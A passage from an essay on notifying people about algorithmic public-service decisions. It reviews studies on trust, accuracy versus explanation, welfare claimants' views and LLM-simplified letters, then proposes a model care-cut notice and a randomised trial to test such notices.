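Contact details came sixth when people ranked the list individually, but groups designing a notice together put them in its top layer. Imagining a real letter seems to have reminded people that they might need to call someone. Many also took "data" to mean their personal data, and cared more about that than about the other data an algorithm used.

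Participants disagreed most about whether to mention risks. Some thought people had a right to know them, while others thought mentioning them would only cause alarm. One woman, whom BritainThinks calls Anita, first gave the policing algorithm 7 out of 10 for trust but ended at 5, partly because of the risks. A man called Peter went from 4 to 7 as he learned more about the same algorithm. The information failed with Anita if its aim was to build trust, but her lower score may have been more sensible if the risks were real.

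Trust depended heavily on what the algorithm was used for, averaging 7.5 out of 10 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment. Participants wanted agencies to do more to tell people about an algorithm when a bad result was more likely or would do more damage. BritainThinks did not ask about benefits or care, but a cut in home care would surely count as serious.

Few participants gave priority to informing experts, although supporters of registers often mention the public's wish for experts to examine systems on its behalf. Asked what mattered most, 12 of 32 participants chose simple information for people about decisions that affect them directly, while three chose detailed information for experts, journalists and charities. Some came to value the detailed information more as they realised how little they would read themselves.

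BritainThinks warns against generalising from such a small group. The participants rated their own understanding of the research at 7.9 out of 10, but nobody tested it. They were also paid to spend hours on the subject with a moderator's help. Although the study is good evidence of what people want after thinking carefully, it is very weak evidence of what they would understand from a letter.

In March 2026 the UK government analysed the records that departments had since published to determine how well they increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. The announcement gives no results and no further detail about the method, and a full report does not appear to be public. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear and complete, but the government would have to question readers to learn whether anyone understood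 them. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a campaign group, welcomes the records but thinks they are "not sufficient in earning trust". He wants governments to ask different communities what limits they would put on AI, according to the Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom*.

### Accuracy against explanation

People might accept a system that explains less if it makes fewer mistakes. For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) put this choice to two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury's 18 members heard from expert witnesses and deliberated for five days. They chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained one that matched the expert, and an unexplained one that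 beat the expert. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Decision | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation, as accurate as an expert | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing the risk that an offender will reoffend | 15 | 13 | 8 |

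In the medical cases, jurors thought the right answer mattered far more than the reasons for it. Discussing the kidney patients, jurors in Coventry said, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". But job applicants and offenders could use an explanation to do better next time, and jurors thought explanations would help people find bias in the data. Jurors tended to think the more accurate system was fairer in medicine, and the explainable one fairer in criminal justice.

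The result for job applicants is shaky, because 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle system while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a worker who supported stroke patients. In the other cases they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Even so, *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* also found that people put accuracy first when they used a slider to trade it against interpretability in five applications of AI.

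The man who lost three hours of home care is more like the job applicant than a medical patient, because he can act on an explanation and may know that the software has a fact wrong. The juries' choice also took accuracy as fixed before anyone sees the reasons. Suppose an unexplained system makes 40 mistakes in 1,000 cases and nobody can spot them. An explained one makes 50, but the people affected get 15 of them corrected, which leaves 35. A benefits office could therefore end up with fewer wrong decisions by using the less accurate software. That depends on how many people manage to correct a mistake, which the juries had no way of knowing.

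### What claimants think

The general public's views can differ from those of the people who depend on a service. Ipsos' *Navigating the AI Transition* reports that people in the UK are open to particular uses of AI in public services but less supportive of automated decisions or of AI allocating resources. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) looked at claimants separately.

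Their first study used a sample of 987 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, about a fifth of whom claimed welfare benefits. Participants chose between a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a claim and an AI program that would be faster but would wrongly refuse more people. On average, they accepted a wrong-refusal rate 2.4 percentage points higher for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than other participants to use the AI program, by an average of 5.9 points on a 100-point scale.

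A British study of 1,462 people, about half of them on Universal Credit, found a similar gap of 5.7 points. Participants slightly preferred a public servant to an AI program even when the two were equally fast and accurate. People who did not claim Universal Credit overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, although they could earn money by guessing correctly. The researchers found no credible evidence that having claimed other benefits in the past improved these guesses. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct.

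In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, although officials may assume that people short of money want a quick decision above all. The two groups gave wrong refusals similar weight. The gaps in the first two studies are modest, but all three studies suggest that an agency relying on a national poll will overestimate how comfortable claimants are with AI.

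Dong and colleagues also told some of the British participants that people could seek redress if they felt the AI program had wrongly refused them. Participants believed this, but being told had no statistically significant effect on their preferences. The Max Planck Society's summary mentions a slight increase in trust, which makes the result sound a little more positive than it was. An agency should not expect to win people over by advertising a right of appeal. The better reason to mention that right is that people who receive a wrong decision need to know they can appeal.

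### Whether clearer letters help

Experiments on official letters come closer to measuring what people can do with information. In *Clearer Governmental Communication*, Beks van Raaij, Podoynitsyna and Kolkman (2024) used three letters about care that were among the hardest to understand in a collection of 200 from Dutch public bodies. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) turn each letter into bullet points and then into an easy text. Seventy-two people took part in early 2023. Each read three letters, in a random mix of original and rewritten versions, and answered questions about what the letter meant and what they should do next.

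With the rewritten letters, scores rose by more than 20% on average on questions about meaning and by 19% on questions about what to do. Readers got over 90% right on both. Older readers did worse on what to do, which is worrying for letters about care. The participants had volunteered online, were reading about somebody else's problem, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each letter. Beks van Raaij and colleagues would like future trials to include more people with little education or with reading disabilities.

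Rewriting can also make a letter worse. An older language model that the researchers tested replaced the Dutch word for "decision" with the word for "response". A legal expert and a linguistic expert rejected its letters because the change was legally wrong and readers might well not realise that they could appeal a "response". Automatic scores were a poor guide to quality. A standard Dutch readability formula rated four of the six letters that ChatGPT rewrote as harder than the originals, but readers did better with all three rewritten letters that the researchers tested on people. An agency that uses language models to rewrite letters needs to have a lawyer check them and to test them on real readers.

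A much larger trial found a smaller benefit. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read original or simplified versions of 31 texts from fields such as medicine, law and finance. The share of questions answered correctly was 3.9 percentage points higher among those who read the simplified versions. The Dutch letters may have improved more because the researchers chose difficult ones, and a trial with 72 people can also overstate an effect by chance. Neither experiment tested an explanation of an automated decision. Agencies are already using the technology. A project described in the OECD's *Text Simplification for Citizens with GenAI* rewrites the service pages of Italy's social security institute, whose website serves 45 million people.

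Plain language does not help if an explanation leaves out the facts people need. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of people dealing with SNAP, the American food assistance programme, found that refused applicants received reasons too vague for them to know what to fix. Others could not check how the agency had calculated their benefit, or did not realise they could challenge an amount it had approved. Participants liked the idea of a language model that would explain why each part of their circumstances counted. To do this reliably, the model would need the agency's actual calculation.

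According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), counterfactual explanations have become the standard way in machine learning research to help affected people understand decisions. They state what would have had to be different for the decision to change. People may not understand them well, however. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants judged loan applications with help from an AI system, and those who saw counterfactuals generally understood the information on their screens less well than other participants. Six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read. Twelve said similar things about rule-based explanations, but another 12 found the rules hard to understand. The participants were acting as loan officers, so refused applicants might react differently.

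Some people will need another person's help, however good the letter is. One participant interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) said of the right to contest a decision that "you cannot even exercise [it] properly without assistance". Interviewees also thought explanation and appeal would be ineffective against a system that was designed to punish people or that disproportionately selected vulnerable groups. They wanted agencies to justify such a system as well as describe it.

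The best evidence for personal help comes from a randomised study in Pennsylvania between 2015 and 2019, described in Governing, an American magazine about state and local government. Compared with no outreach, simplified letters about SNAP food benefits nearly doubled enrolment, and letters plus help with the application tripled it. The study looked at applications rather than appeals, but appeals are probably harder to complete, so help might matter even more for them.

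### When to tell people, and how much

People have little attention to spare when they open a decision letter. Waterfield (2026), in *Moving beyond clear and simple to reach overwhelmed users*, describes how Social Security Scotland tested its benefit letters on clients. In the first five seconds, clients saw a bright pink box with the words "Notice of determination", a logo and an address, but not the decision. One trial version kept much of the old structure, and clients flicked between pages to compare repeated figures, lost their place and dropped sheets on the floor. They read a shorter version more calmly and found the main points faster. The final design opens with the decision as a bold headline, and everyone in the tests recognised it immediately. Waterfield does not say how many clients took part, and there was no randomised comparison, but the evidence about the pink box is convincing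 because the testers saw the problem happen.

BritainThinks' participants would have had to read past that box to find anything about an algorithm. The two studies are compatible if the letter states the decision first, then briefly describes the software on the same page. Most of what a public record contains would be kept elsewhere.

Telling people about an algorithm in the decision letter is sometimes too late. BritainThinks' participants wanted a job advertisement to mention the algorithm, so that applicants would know about it before applying, and a later email to explain how it had assessed them. The case for early notice is even stronger in home care, where an older woman who tells an assessor that she "manages" might answer more fully if she knew that software would use her answers to set her hours of care.

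The agency should also explain decisions that look favourable. Experts interviewed for *The explanation dialogues* (2025) noted that people may ask fewer questions about a good result but may still want to check that it is accurate. Someone who receives five hours of care may see this as good news even though the rules entitle her to eight. The SNAP applicants who did not know they could challenge an approved amount were in a similar position.

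The Center for Civic Design's *Form letters that actually inform* recommends letting the computer insert only the passages that fit each person's circumstances, so that nobody has to guess which parts apply. This is sensible for an automated system, which already holds the facts it used. Some people will also need the information on paper or in person. In research on a planned government data library, people without internet access strongly emphasised having information in physical places, according to the *National Data Library report executive summary* from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT.

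### A model notice

The council could write to the man whose care it is cutting as follows.

> Your home care will fall from 10 to 7 hours a week on 1 March. Software worked out your hours. We use it to give people with similar needs similar hours. It counted 4 hours for washing and dressing and 3 for meals. It counted none for evenings because our records show that your daughter lives with you. Ana Reid, a care officer, checked the result and can change it. If anything is wrong or missing, you can call 555 0100 or visit the town hall. An independent adviser can help you for free. You can appeal until 28 February and send new evidence. You will keep your 10 hours until we decide. You can find more about the software at the town hall and on our website.

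If his daughter moved out in November, he can see the mistake at once and knows whom to call.

Nobody has tested this notice, and the evidence for its parts is uneven.

| Part of the notice | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decision first | Clients recognised it immediately in the tests that Waterfield describes | No figures and no control group |
| The software's role and purpose | BritainThinks' participants ranked these highest | A preference, not a measured benefit |
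| Hours counted and records used | SNAP applicants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* could not check their amounts | Reveals a need, but not that a list of amounts meets it |
| The officer's role and power | BritainThinks' participants wanted to know when a human is involved | They ranked responsibility seventh of nine |
| Telephone and town hall | BritainThinks and DSIT both found a demand for offline information | A preference |
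| Free adviser | Help increased enrolment in the study that Governing describes | Applications, not appeals |
| Deadline for appeal | Beks van Raaij and colleagues found that clearer letters help people know what to do | Did not count appeals |
| New evidence | None | |
| Care continues during an appeal | None | |
| Where to find more | BritainThinks' participants wanted everything available somewhere | Few expected to look |

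The two parts without evidence from these studies may still be among the most useful. They give the man a real chance to correct the record without losing care while he waits, which depends more on policy than on wording. The council can also print the sentence about Ana Reid only if it is true. Under Australia's current aged care rules, an honest letter would have to say that the official who approved the level could not choose another.

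The third paragraph is written for a rules-based system, whose calculation the council can copy into the letter. A predictive model may not produce such a list of hours.

### A trial of notices

An agency can learn whether notices help people correct wrong decisions only if it knows which decisions were wrong, including those nobody appealed. It could randomly assign people to receive its current letter, the model notice, or the model notice followed by a call from an independent adviser. After the appeal deadline, reviewers would contact a random sample from each group and decide their cases afresh, without knowing which letter each person had received. The main result would be the share of wrong decisions that people had managed to get corrected.

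If the current letter leads to the correction of 20% of wrong decisions, the agency needs about 290 wrong decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. If one decision in ten is wrong, that means reviewing about 2,900 cases per group. An agency with a higher error rate could review fewer. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, cite an estimate that 44% of SNAP refusals are incorrect, and at that rate about 660 reviews per group would be enough. Some agencies already have reviewers. In American unemployment insurance, federal and state teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter.

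The same paper illustrates why the agency should test the letters at the same time instead of comparing a new letter's results with last year's. Magesh and colleagues worked with Colorado's labour department on a language model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. The questions were much better than those in the historical records, and examiners who used the tool rated it highly. But in a randomised trial on real past cases, a quality assurance team found them no better than questions from examiners who worked under the same conditions without the model, and the tool saved no time. A new letter could also seem to work because of something else that changed that year, such as more staff answering the telephones.

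The agency should also count appeals against correct decisions, because a letter that made everyone appeal would correct more mistakes but could overwhelm the tribunal. A short survey could test whether people understood the reasons and how much they trusted the result. Ideally, the new notice would raise trust among people with correct decisions and lower it among people with wrong ones. The agency should then correct every mistake the reviewers find, whether or not the person appealed. If the adviser's call helps far more than the new wording, the agency would do better to pay for advisers than to keep redrafting the letter.
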